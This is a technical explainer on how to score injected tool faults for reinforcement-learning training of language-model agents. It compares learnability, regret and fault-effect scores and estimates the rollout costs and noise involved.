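# Estimating how informative a fault is for training when agent episodes are long and costly

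## What is an informative fault, and why is it expensive to find one?

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by calling tools. It might search a database, run a command or cancel an order, then read the result and choose its next action. Real tools sometimes fail because requests time out, credentials expire, or servers return incomplete or outdated data. Agents trained only with working tools tend to handle these failures badly, so several research groups now break tools on purpose during training, hoping the agent will learn to recover. A *fault* is a failure that someone introduces deliberately in this way.

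A fault is *informative* if training on it would substantially improve the current agent. Measuring that improvement directly would mean training a separate copy of the agent on each candidate fault and seeing how much better each copy became, which would take many times as much compute as the training run itself. So people estimate it with a score, and most scores require the agent to attempt the same task under the same fault several times.

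An *episode* or *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, from first action to final outcome. The *policy* is the agent's current behaviour, which Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) define in their survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* as a mapping from everything the agent has seen and done so far to a probability distribution over its next action. Because the policy is probabilistic, two rollouts of the same task can end differently, so each combination of task and fault has a *pass rate* p, the probability that the current policy succeeds. A *curriculum* is a rule for choosing what the agent practises next based on what it can do now. Li and colleagues give the usual argument for having one, which is that the difficulty of a fixed set of training data stays the same while the model changes, so data that is too hard for the model destabilises training and data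 that is too easy stops producing gains. *SENTINEL* (2026) likewise argues that, for tool-using agents, fixed task sets may waste rollouts on tasks that are too easy, too hard or unrelated to the agent's actual weaknesses.

Tools can fail in many ways besides returning an error. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and can alter characters in a reply, substitute words, change a data type, return an error message, delay the answer or never answer at all. Each fault can be permanent, occur once, or come and go. The paper bases its mix of faults on 57,240 discussion threads in public software repositories. Under that mix, the average task-completion score of two open models fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and the model with 120 billion parameters kept no larger a share of its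 score than the one with 20 billion. These results show that the models have plenty to learn about handling faults, but the experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show which faults would be useful to train on.

### Learning from a group of rollouts

Most of the agents discussed here learn by group-relative training, of which the best-known version is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). The procedure takes one task and runs the current policy on it G times. A checker gives each rollout a reward $r_i$, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. The algorithm then computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the G rewards and assigns every rollout an *advantage*:

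$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Finally, it updates the model's weights to make actions in rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and actions in rollouts with a negative advantage less probable, while limiting how far one update can move the policy.

If two of eight rollouts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Each success has a larger effect on the update because successes are rarer. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero (implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero). The same happens when all eight succeed. In both cases the reward contributes nothing to the weight update, even though all eight episodes had to be run.

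With pass-or-fail rewards and a pass rate of $p$, all eight episodes in a group get the same reward with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. This is under 1% when $p$ is 0.5, about 17% when $p$ is 0.2 or 0.8, and 66% when $p$ is 0.05 or 0.95. A fault on which the agent nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds therefore wastes most of its training groups.

### How faults enter training

The simplest method is to break tools at random. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, replayed agents on nine public benchmarks and found 24,510 genuine error messages among 177,700 tool replies, which they sorted into eight families. During training, they replaced tool replies with errors from these families at a preset probability. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, also broke tools at random and disturbed the simulated user's instructions, but they made the disturbances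 more frequent and more severe when the agent's success rate on disturbed rollouts came within 5 percentage points of its rate on clean ones. They trained models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. On the retail portion of a noisy benchmark, the 8-billion model reached an average success rate of 36.4%, compared with 31.8% after training with the same underlying algorithm but no noise, and 24.1% before training.

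When tools break at random, though, the reward can misrepresent how well an agent recovers. An agent that blindly retries looks robust if a timeout clears on the next call, and an agent that recovers sensibly may still get a poor reward if the timeout persists. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by fixing at the start of each episode what kind of recovery is possible. In the mildest of its three scenarios, no failure is permanent. Each tool call has a 60% chance of a normal reply and a 40% chance of one of nine failures, with at most five failures in an episode and at most two in a row on the same tool, so retrying can work. Six of the nine failures are explicit, such as a timeout or a server error. The other three are silent, meaning that the tool runs normally but the agent receives missing fields, out-of-date values, or numbers shifted by 10 to 25%. Another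 scenario blocks one of several equivalent tools for the whole episode, so that an agent that cannot fetch a product by its ID has to look it up by name. In the harshest scenario, the environment blocks every viable path, and the right response is to stop and escalate.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, with an 8-billion one as a check, on 937 simulated retail customer-service tasks, and held back another 402 for testing. Each task got 16 rollouts, eight clean and eight faulty. Their curriculum had five phases, beginning with only the mildest scenario and ending with a 30/45/25 mix of all three. The agent advanced when it crossed hand-set thresholds, such as switching tools more than 25% of the time while passing more than 25% of tasks. During training, the prompt also included Bayesian Tool Memory, which consisted of statistics on how often episodes had recovered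 from each error on each tool, a list of substitute tools, and some rules about retrying. They added it because the untrained model's rollouts rarely contained enough successful recoveries to learn from, which is the problem of the all-failing group. They also gave failed episodes partial credit for correct steps. Without that credit, 38% of the training tasks showed no variation in reward.

With faults and the standard tools, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model passed 20.1% of the held-out tasks. Training raised this to 26.4% without the memory at test time. The memory alone, with no training, gave 36.9%, and the two together gave 40.8%. Success without faults stayed at about 64% throughout. The agent therefore retained a gain of about 6 points from training, though a well-written prompt helped more. Each model was trained only once, and another run might have given different results.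 The harshest scenario was also less informative than it might seem, because the benchmark gives no credit for stopping correctly. A fault that leaves no route to success has a pass rate of zero by construction, so only partial credit can distinguish between its rollouts.

The gains were uneven across the nine failures, which is more relevant here. The table compares the 4-billion-parameter model before and after training, with the memory present both times.

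| Failure | Chance per call | Pass rate before training | Pass rate after training | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema drift (changed field names) | 3% | 27.5% | 40.0% | 12.5 |
| Factual error | 5% | 29.2% | 39.8% | 10.5 |
| Authorisation error | 3% | 25.9% | 36.1% | 10.2 |
| Rate limit | 5% | 33.1% | 40.5% | 7.3 |
| Timeout | 6% | 32.5% | 38.1% | 5.6 |
| Stale data | 4% | 31.6% | 37.0% | 5.4 |
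| Partial data | 5% | 29.1% | 33.6% | 4.5 |
| Server error | 5% | 31.2% | 34.8% | 3.6 |
| Malformed response | 4% | 36.8% | 37.8% | 1.0 |

The two failures that training used least often, schema drift and authorisation errors, are among the three with the largest gains, while the gain for timeouts, the most common failure, ranks in the middle. If those differences are real, a trainer who knew them in advance would have sampled the nine failures in quite different proportions. The differences may be partly noise, because they are point estimates from one training run, and a failure whose "before" figure was low by chance will show a large gain for that reason alone. Still, this is about as close as the published work on tool faults comes to measuring informativeness itself, and producing the nine estimates took a complete training run.

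Methods that train on clean and faulty rollouts side by side differ in whether they put them all in one group. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues do, as do Dong and colleagues, while Chen, Cai and colleagues compute the mean and standard deviation separately for the two kinds. The choice matters when a fault is so severe that all eight clean rollouts succeed and all eight faulty ones fail. With separate statistics, the rewards within each half are identical, so the fault contributes nothing to training. With pooled statistics and pass-or-fail rewards, every clean rollout gets an advantage of +1 and every faulty one gets −1, so the update discourages whatever the agent did under the fault, including sensible attempts at recovery. The fault then produces a large training signal that doesn't distinguish better recoveries from worse ones.

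### Noise inside the model

People also train agents to withstand disturbances other than tool faults. In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) disturb the model's internals rather than its environment. They are concerned with what happens when someone compresses a trained agent to make it cheaper to run. During training, they multiply the activity of each channel in the model's feed-forward layers (the parts of the network that process each token separately) by one plus a random number drawn from a normal distribution.

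The tests used a 1.5-billion-parameter model in two text environments, a simulated household (ALFWorld) and a simulated shop (WebShop). Training with uniform noise, which is the same size on every channel, did not help in the shop. Under strong noise at test time, the agent trained this way succeeded on 17.9% of tasks, compared with 18.7% for an agent trained without noise, a difference well within the spread between training runs. Uniform noise also appeared to reduce success in normal operation, from 57.0% to 50.6%. Scaling the noise to each channel's sensitivity did help, with less noise where a small disturbance changes the training objective a lot. The agent trained this way succeeded on 30.1% of tasks under strong noise and 60.0% without noise.

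The choice of disturbance therefore mattered more than the presence of one, at least in the shop. Making that choice takes little extra compute. Wang and colleagues define a channel's sensitivity as the squared derivative of the training objective with respect to the noise on that channel. They get it for every channel at once by passing their existing rollouts through the model one more time, so they need no new episodes. This method doesn't work for a tool fault. A timeout on the third call to a payment service, for example, happens outside the model, so there is no derivative to take with respect to it. The direct way to find out how the timeout affects the agent is to cause it and watch what happens.

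### What it costs to score 500 faults

Suppose an agent's episodes take about 50 tool calls and a trainer has 500 candidate faults. That number is reasonable, because the retail environment of Chen, Nguyen and colleagues has 16 standard tools. Nine failures per tool, each in permanent, one-off and intermittent form, would give 432 faults, without counting the different points in an episode at which each could occur.

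The obvious way to score a fault is to run the agent under it several times and count successes. With eight rollouts per fault, the number of faulty rollouts in one of the groups above, scoring 500 faults takes 500 × 8 = 4,000 episodes, or 200,000 tool calls. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 software-engineering episodes that used 25.58 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), or about 426,000 per episode. At that rate, scoring all 500 faults once takes about 1.7 billion tokens.

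This is probably an underestimate for the agent in question, because those episodes averaged about 31 tool calls, not 50. Their average of 426,000 tokens is also larger than the longest context any of the models could hold, so the total must count text that the model rereads at each step, and this rereading grows faster than the number of steps. A 50-call episode would need about 680,000 tokens if the total grows in proportion to the number of calls, or about 1.1 million if it grows with the square. Customer-service episodes use far fewer tokens, and the untrained agent in Bench2Robust used about 88,000 over 12 steps. The calculations from here on use 426,000 tokens per episode as a rough figure for software engineering.

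The same study used roughly 3,500 GPU-hours for its 40,000 episodes on locally run models of 32 billion parameters. That is a little over five minutes per episode on one A100, a data-centre chip, or about 350 GPU-hours for the 4,000 episodes. A server with eight of these chips would take nearly two days to run them, and the agent would learn nothing in that time.

If a fault turns out to be worth training on, its eight rollouts can go straight into an update as an ordinary group. But a selective curriculum rejects many candidate faults, and the rollouts on those are wasted.

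Faults have to be rescored during training because a score describes the policy that produced it, and every update changes the policy. A fault that was far too hard in the first week of training may be the right difficulty in the third. Ten scoring passes over the course of training would take 40,000 episodes and 17 billion tokens. That is nearly as many episodes as the whole Bench2Robust training run, which would take about 45,000 if it ran to the end (937 tasks, 16 rollouts each, three passes through the data).

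Most methods for scoring training tasks were first developed in small simulated worlds such as grid mazes, where a "level" is a generated layout, the policy is a small network, and a researcher can roll out thousands of levels with very little compute. Li and colleagues describe such simulators as having predefined states and actions and fixed dynamics, whereas the actions of a language-model agent are mostly text that a large model has to generate, token by token, over a growing history. In a maze, it is reasonable to estimate the success rate on every level by brute force and keep the best few, which is roughly how Sampling For Learnability works. With 500 faults and 50-call episodes, the same procedure competes with training for compute.

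## What should the score measure: success-rate variance, regret or the effect of the fault?

Running an agent eight times under a fault gives an estimate of p, its pass rate with the fault present. To judge informativeness from this, a trainer has to choose a score, and there are three main candidates. *Learnability* is p(1 − p), the variance of a pass-or-fail outcome. It peaks at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. *Regret* is the best success rate any policy could achieve under the fault minus the current policy's success rate. The *fault effect* is the pass rate on the same task without the fault minus p.

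These scores can disagree completely. The table below shows four invented faults, assuming an ideal agent would succeed 95% of the time wherever success is possible.

| Fault | Pass rate without fault | Pass rate with fault | Learnability | Fault effect | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, on a coin-flip task | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Recoverable | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
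| Unrecoverable | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| Rarely recovered | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0475 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Learnability and the fault effect rank the four faults in exactly opposite orders. The harmless fault has the highest learnability because the agent fails half the time for reasons unrelated to the fault. Training on that task may still be worthwhile, since the agent falls 0.45 short of the ideal. But the gap is the same when the tools work, so the fault causes none of the regret. Ranking faults by p(1 − p) will therefore select some only because they occur in tasks where the agent's success is uncertain.

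The unrecoverable and rarely recovered faults have nearly the same pass rate, but the agent can learn nothing about completing the task from the first and more from the second than from any other fault in the table. Learnability is close to zero for both. With eight rollouts, the agent will fail all eight under the rarely recovered fault 66% of the time, and the two estimates are then identical. The fault effect doesn't identify the more useful fault either, because it is slightly higher for the unrecoverable one.

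### Learning progress

All three scores are substitutes for *learning progress*, which Pappalardo, Herr and Rocktäschel (2026), in *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models*, define as the change in performance on a task m over the next n curriculum decisions:

$$LP(m, \pi_i, n) = P(m; \pi_{i+n}) - P(m; \pi_i)$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the policy after i decisions and P is its performance. The informativeness of a fault is the progress that training on that fault would cause, which differs from the progress a trainer observes when the agent practises many faults at once. The gains on nine kinds of tool failure in the previous section are observed progress. Some of the gain on changed field names, for example, may have come from practice with the other eight kinds.

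Nobody can observe future progress, so most methods based on it use recent progress instead, usually favouring the task on which the agent has lately improved most. Pappalardo and colleagues give three conditions that together make it optimal to choose the task with the greatest expected progress on itself. All tasks must matter equally, training on one must not change performance on the others, and training on one must not change how much the agent can gain from later training. Tool faults are likely to break the second condition, and a trainer would want them to, because an agent that learns to double-check a suspicious reply from one tool should start double-checking replies from other tools as well.

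Recent progress is also uninformative about any task the agent has never solved. The rarely recovered fault and the unrecoverable one would both score zero until the agent first recovered from the former. Because progress is the difference between two measured pass rates, measuring it takes two rounds of rollouts and the result carries the noise of both. Recent progress is probably the best definition of what a trainer wants, but it doesn't provide a way to measure that with few rollouts.

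### Where p(1 − p) comes from

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons for using learnability, p(1 − p), when the only reward is for reaching the goal. First, the pass rate p is the chance that a rollout produces a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the most the agent could still improve, so their product resembles an expected improvement. Second, the product is the variance of the outcome, so it measures how inconsistent the agent is. Third, it cites a derivation in *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Tzannetos, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the ProCuRL method.

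The derivation uses a deliberately tiny problem. The agent makes one choice between two actions. The good action succeeds with probability p* and the bad one always fails. If the agent picks the good action with probability q, its pass rate is p = p*q. It learns by REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, which in this setup changes the policy only after a success. With learning rate η, each success raises the good action's parameter by η(1 − q) and lowers the bad action's by the same amount, so the parameters move 2η(1 − q) closer to their ideal values. Successes occur with probability p, and q equals p/p*, so the expected improvement from one attempt is

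$$2\eta\, p\left(1 - \frac{p}{p^*}\right)$$

When p* is 1, this becomes 2ηp(1 − p), which is proportional to learnability. As before, the derivation relies on the unrealistic assumption that practising one task has no effect on any other.

The rule did work in small simulated worlds. In one, an agent had to turn one 4×4 grid into another using six simple commands. After a million training steps, agents trained on tasks chosen by p(1 − p) solved 76% of the training tasks, compared with 64% for tasks chosen at random, 11% for a curriculum that favoured high pass rates, and 1% for one that favoured low pass rates. But estimating the pass rates from rollouts raised the total from 1 million environment steps to 34 million. When Tzannetos and colleagues re-estimated the pass rates less often, the total fell to 2.4 million steps and the agents solved 73%.

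There is a second argument for learnability, which concerns the size of the weight update. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, consider a task with reward r of 1 or 0 and a gradient estimate g = (r − p)S. The vector S is the *score function*, the direction in weight space that makes the agent's chosen actions more probable. Subtracting p, the average reward, reduces noise in the same way as subtracting the group mean in GRPO. Let $s_1$ be the average squared length of S among successful attempts and $s_0$ the average among failures. A success has probability p and contributes $(1-p)^2 s_1$, while a failure has probability 1 − p and contributes $p^2 s_0$, so

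$$E\|g\|^2 = p(1-p)^2 s_1 + (1-p)p^2 s_0 = p(1-p)\,[(1-p)s_1 + p s_0]$$

Guo and colleagues assume *bounded score variation*, meaning that $s_1$ and $s_0$ both lie between two positive constants, $c_{min}$ and $c_{max}$. The expression in square brackets is a weighted average of $s_1$ and $s_0$, so it lies between the same constants, and the expected squared gradient lies between $c_{min}\,p(1-p)$ and $c_{max}\,p(1-p)$. They state this bound as Proposition 1 and conclude from it that tasks of intermediate difficulty carry the strongest learning signal.

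The algebra is right, but the conclusion is weaker than it seems. If $c_{max}$ is four times $c_{min}$, the bounds allow a fault with a pass rate of 0.07 to produce as large a gradient as one with a pass rate of 0.5. The assumption also covers only one type of task, so comparing two faults requires the same constants to hold for both.

A large gradient also isn't necessarily useful. Suppose success depends on a coin flip that the agent cannot influence. The pass rate is 0.5 and individual gradients are large, but they point in random directions and average to zero, so the agent learns nothing. Learnability gives this task its maximum score, while ProCuRL's formula gives it zero because p already equals p*.

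### Training a simulator to aim for 50%

Guo and colleagues built a system around this idea in which one language model writes tasks for another. Both start as the same 7-billion-parameter model. The simulator writes a batch of n variations on a task, including the tool descriptions and a way of checking the answer. The agent attempts them and succeeds on k, giving an estimated success rate $\hat{p} = k/n$. The simulator's reward is

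$$R = \exp(-\beta(\hat{p} - 0.5)^2)$$

where β sets how quickly the reward falls away from 50%. Since p(1 − p) equals 0.25 − (p − 0.5)², ranking by this reward is the same as ranking by estimated learnability. (Guo and colleagues also show that ranking errors become exponentially rarer as rollouts accumulate.) GRPO then updates the agent, and the simulator is fine-tuned on its own tasks, with more weight on those that earned a higher reward. Batches more than 0.1 away from 50% do not count towards the simulator's update.

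The agent's success rate on generated tasks began at 14% and then stayed mostly between 40% and 60%, while its response length, a rough indicator of difficulty, grew by 49%. Its average score over five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 53.6, but much of that gain may come from simply having new tasks. The fairer comparison is with a simulator that also wrote new tasks throughout training but was not trained to target a 50% success rate. The full system scored 12.3% higher than that version on a function-calling benchmark. None of these experiments involved tool faults, and the evaluation split household tasks into single steps and scored function-calling conversations one turn at a time, so the results are weak evidence about long episodes.

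Averaging over variations can also be misleading. If the agent always solves half the tasks in a batch and never solves the other half, the batch gets the highest possible reward, although no task in it has any learnability. A trainer who scores "timeout on the payment tool" by pooling results across many tasks can run into the same problem. A pooled pass rate of 0.5 could mean that the agent passes every task half the time, or that the timeout is trivial in half the tasks and fatal in the rest. In group-relative training, each group comes from one task, so only the pass rate on that task indicates whether the group will contain both successes and failures.

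### Is half the right success rate?

In the ProCuRL formula, expected improvement is highest when the agent's pass rate is p*/2, where p* is the best possible pass rate. That equals 0.5 only if a perfect agent would always succeed, and faults are especially likely to prevent that. Suppose a server stays down for the whole episode 60% of the time and no other route exists. Then p* is 0.4, and an agent that has reached 0.4 has nothing left to learn. Yet its learnability is 0.24, higher than the 0.16 for an agent at 0.2, where the formula puts the greatest expected improvement. Tzannetos and colleagues set p* to 1 in their experiments because they didn't know its true value, and they acknowledge that this could be a poor choice when every p* is below 0.5.

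The best pass rate falls further if the agent also learns from failures. Tzannetos and colleagues analyse an abstract agent that closes a fraction α of its remaining gap after a success and a smaller fraction β after a failure. Its expected improvement is

$$(p^* - p)\,[\alpha p + \beta(1-p)]$$

When p* is 1 and β is a quarter of α, the peak is at a pass rate of one third. If β is at least half of α, the best task is one the agent never solves. That extreme case doesn't apply to GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards, because a group of identical failures produces no update. It is more plausible when failed episodes earn partial credit.

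GRPO weakens the preference for a pass rate of 0.5 in another way. Proposition 1 describes updates that subtract the average reward, but GRPO, in the form given earlier, also divides by the standard deviation. The average squared advantage is therefore exactly 1 in every group that contains both outcomes. For example, in a group of eight with two successes, two squared advantages are 3 and six are one third, which average to 1. The pass rate still affects the chance of getting a mixed group, but for groups of eight that chance is low only when the pass rate is close to 0 or 1.

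This partly justifies using learnability, p(1 − p). It excludes faults on which the agent always or never succeeds, and its exact peak matters little if success rates between about 0.2 and 0.8 all give nearly as many usable groups. The case for using it as a filter is much stronger than the case for treating a fault at 0.5 as more valuable than one at 0.3.

### Regret and the problem of impossible faults

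Regret became a curriculum score through *unsupervised environment design*, in which an algorithm sets the free parameters of a simulated environment, such as the positions of walls in a maze, to suit the agent it is training. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term. Setting the parameters at random produces few interesting mazes. Minimax training, which trains an adversary to make the agent fail, produces mazes with no path to the goal.

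PAIRED adds a second learning agent (the *antagonist*) alongside the agent in training (the *protagonist*). An adversary builds an environment, and both agents attempt it several times. The estimate of regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. Neither agent can solve an impossible maze, so its estimated regret is zero and the adversary has no reason to build it. In a labyrinth that none of the agents had seen in training, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% after minimax training and 0% after training on random mazes.

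Another experiment in the PAIRED paper is closer to fault injection. An adversary applied extra forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot, and the maximum force increased over the first 300 rounds of training. Once the minimax adversary reached full strength, it made the task impossible and the robot's reward fell to zero. The PAIRED adversary kept the task solvable without a hand-tuned limit on its forces. Ranking tool faults by how often they make the agent fail has the same flaw as the minimax adversary, because it favors faults that make the task impossible.

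Regret therefore distinguishes unrecoverable faults from rarely recovered ones, which learnability cannot do. Rutherford and colleagues found that it performs well as a curriculum score in settings where they could compute it. But computing it requires the best achievable success rate for every fault, which is unknown in all but the simplest tasks. Many methods approximate regret from a critic's errors, which has its own problems. PAIRED uses an antagonist as an imperfect substitute for an optimal agent. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (Jiang, 2023) reports that in simulated car racing the adversary often exploited the difference between the two agents by producing simple tracks that happened to favour the antagonist. For a large language model, training a second agent would also add greatly to the cost.

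Existing results sometimes give a lower bound on regret, because the best achievable success rate is at least that of any agent already run. In Bench2Robust, for example, training and the memory together raised the pass rate on faulty tasks by about 21 percentage points. If that figure is accurate, the untrained agent's average regret on those tasks was at least that large.

Regret, even if known exactly, does not measure how quickly the agent can learn. The rarely recovered fault has a regret of 0.90, but two thirds of its groups would contain no success. Dennis and colleagues argue that regret favours the easiest task the agent cannot yet do, but their argument depends on a reward with a bonus for finishing sooner. A pass-or-fail reward has no such bonus, so a fault slightly beyond the agent's reach and one far beyond it can have the same regret. ProCuRL's general rule, p(p* − p), addresses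 this by multiplying regret by the pass rate. The recoverable fault then scores 0.175 and the rarely recovered one 0.045. These scores seem about right for choosing the next update, but using them could postpone the rarely recovered fault for a very long time.

### What the agent gets to see

Whether an agent can recover also depends on whether anything it sees later reveals the fault. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected false information into simulated airline and retail tasks in 1,191 runs with five agent configurations. In one of its four faults, the agent asks a tool to change a reservation, and the tool reports success but changes nothing. The agent can discover this by rereading the reservation. For each run, the study recorded whether the agent *adopted* the false information, by treating it as true in a message or action, and when the agent saw evidence against it.

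In the main analysis, agents adopted the false success message in 101 of 141 runs. In 17 of those 101 runs, the agent had seen contrary evidence before first using the information. In 27 it saw the evidence only afterwards, and in 57 it never did. Results differed widely between models. deepseek-v4-pro never saw the evidence in its 30 runs and adopted the falsehood every time, while gpt-5.6-luna saw it in time in all 29 of its runs and adopted the falsehood once. The deepseek-v4-pro results alone might suggest that the fault was unrecoverable, when in fact the agent had never looked for the evidence. In PAIRED's terms, gpt-5.6-luna would make a good antagonist for this fault.

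The interface also mattered. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation back, adoption rose from 76 of 115 runs to all 115, and the evidence no longer arrived in time in any run. The same failure can therefore be moderately difficult or nearly hopeless depending on a detail of the surrounding software, so a score for "silent write failure" in one environment may not apply in another.

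Another of their faults moved a return flight to an earlier date. The same tool reply contained the evidence agents needed to notice the error, but all 149 evaluable runs adopted the wrong date. If avoiding adoption counts as success, learnability is zero, and so is PAIRED's estimate of regret, because no available antagonist does better. The study involved no training, so it is unclear whether training would help, but a trainer using either score would never select this fault.

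He and colleagues checked for this without a better agent. They admitted a fault only after constructing a *witness*, a legal sequence of tool calls that would let the agent see the contrary evidence before relying on the false information. The witness did not have to finish the task, so it shows that an agent could detect the fault, but not that it could succeed. A witness that completed the task would prove that success is possible, but none exists for the Bench2Robust scenario that blocks every path. Constructing a witness takes work, but only once per fault, whereas a pass rate changes throughout training.

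### Subtracting the clean run

The fault effect has a precedent in robotics. Dennis and colleagues describe earlier work that varied a simulator's settings and learned which ones reduced performance most compared with a reference environment. The measure is attractive because it removes the task's own difficulty from the score, so the harmless fault on the coin-flip task scores zero. It requires clean rollouts, but these can be few. If 500 faults are spread over 50 tasks, eight clean rollouts per task add 400 episodes to the 4,000 faulty ones. Methods that train on clean and faulty rollouts side by side already have the clean ones.

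Scoring faults by their effect favours the most destructive ones. Among faults on tasks with the same clean pass rate, it gives the same ranking as failure rate. The curriculum that solved 1% of its grid tasks chose what to practise by failure rate. The fault effect on its own is therefore a poor way to choose training data, and is better suited to showing whether a fault matters at all.

The effect of the fault can be combined with regret, however. Regret on the faulty task minus regret on the clean one equals the fault's effect on the current agent minus its effect on an ideal agent, which is the avoidable part of the damage. For the four faults in the table, this difference is 0 for the harmless one, 0.25 for the recoverable one, 0 for the unrecoverable one and 0.90 for the one that the agent rarely recovers from. Of all the scores considered here, it comes closest to measuring how much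 an agent can learn from a fault about handling faults.

ProCuRL's score, p(p* − p), still requires knowing an ideal agent's pass rate, p*. A rough substitute is to use the agent's own clean pass rate for p*, which gives the faulty pass rate multiplied by the fault effect. The four faults then score 0, 0.175, 0 and 0.045. This score appears to be untested on tool faults, and it has at least one clear flaw. If the server that is down 60% of the time is used in a task with a clean pass rate of 0.95, the fault still scores 0.22 for an agent that already handles it perfectly.

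## How many rollouts does one fault need?

Every score in the previous section depends on at least one pass rate, and the direct way to estimate a pass rate is to run the agent repeatedly. If n rollouts produce k successes, the estimate is $\hat{p} = k/n$. Provided the rollouts are independent and the policy stays the same throughout, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth is its *standard error*:

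$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The numerator is learnability, so the most learnable faults also have the pass rates that are hardest to estimate. The table gives the standard error when p is 0.5 and the tokens needed to reach that precision for 500 faults, at the earlier rate of 426,000 tokens per episode.

| Rollouts per fault | Standard error | Episodes for 500 faults | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
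| 4 | 0.25 | 2,000 | 0.9 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 4,000 | 1.7 |
| 16 | 0.125 | 8,000 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 50,000 | 21.3 |

Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. Episode length does not appear in the formula. A 50-call episode that ends in a pass or a fail gives as much information about p as a coin flip with the same odds, but uses several hundred thousand tokens.

The formula misleads when every rollout ends the same way. After eight failures out of eight, the estimate is 0, and putting 0 into the formula gives a standard error of 0, as if eight episodes had settled the matter. A Bayesian estimate avoids this. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible pass rates, and the convenient choice is a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, which has the same effect as a imaginary successes and b imaginary failures. After k real successes in n rollouts, the updated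 distribution (the *posterior*) is

$$p \sim \text{Beta}(a+k,\; b+n-k), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{a+k}{a+b+n}$$

Setting a = b = 1 treats all pass rates as equally likely beforehand. Eight failures in eight rollouts then give a posterior mean of 0.1 and a 95% probability that p is below 0.28. That range includes both the unrecoverable fault and the rarely recovered one from the previous section. Four successes in eight give a mean of 0.5 and a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.79.

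### How much agents vary between identical runs

These formulas would matter less if agents nearly always passed or nearly always failed each task. To find out how much results vary, Bjarnason and colleagues collected the 60,000 episodes that supplied the token costs used here. They used the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must resolve a real issue in a software project and unit tests check the result. They ran three models on two *scaffolds* (the software that gives a model its prompts and tools), each at two temperature settings. Each of the 12 resulting configurations attempted every task ten times.

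Across ten runs of the same configuration, the best and worst results differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. According to the paper, detecting a true improvement of 2 points takes about nine runs of each agent, or 4,500 episodes, and detecting an improvement of 1 point takes 36 runs.

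The 1.5-point spread is the noise in an average over 500 tasks. The variance of that average is the mean of p(1 − p) over the tasks, divided by 500, so a standard deviation of 1.5 points implies a mean learnability, p(1 − p), of about 0.11. The result of one rollout on one task therefore typically has a standard deviation of about 34 points, which is the noise a trainer faces when scoring a single fault on a single task.

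The study also shows how often a group of rollouts would be usable for training. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of tasks in an average run on the R2E-Gym scaffold. With five attempts at each task, it would solve 52.9% at least once and 15.5% all five times. The difference, about 37%, is the share of tasks on which a group of five would contain both successes and failures.

Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. The spread was just as wide at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token, because inference software rounds numbers differently depending on the hardware and on which requests it processes together. Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the agent's behavior. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks on the simpler scaffold at its usual temperature and 20.4% at temperature 0, so pass rates measured at 0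 would describe a different policy from the one in training.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced the variation to small differences near the start. At its usual temperature, DeepSWE-preview's runs of the same task typically diverged at the fifth token. At temperature 0, they typically diverged at the 56th, still within the first 1% of the episode. In one example at temperature 0, two runs of another model were identical for 93 tokens before one set out to "search for" a class in the Django web framework and the other to "check" the source code. The first searched only one file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

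One example can't show that the early wording decided the outcome, and two runs that differ at token 5 may still take the same actions. According to the paper, longer episodes should also vary more. That may be true of the agent's actions, but the variance of a pass-or-fail result depends only on the pass rate p and can't exceed 0.25. A longer episode produces a noisier result only if its length moves the pass rate closer to one half. In fault injection, early divergence means that if a fault occurs at the thirtieth call, the rollouts will already be in different situations, so comparing them measures those differences as well as the response to the fault.

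In longer episodes, an agent's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 office tasks in real business software, operated through a browser, often for more than 100 steps. Each task has a checklist, and the score is the weighted share of items completed. On a task about handling a staff grievance, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000, 0.214 and 0.679 in three runs from identical starting states. On an expense claim, Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10, while Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 all three times.

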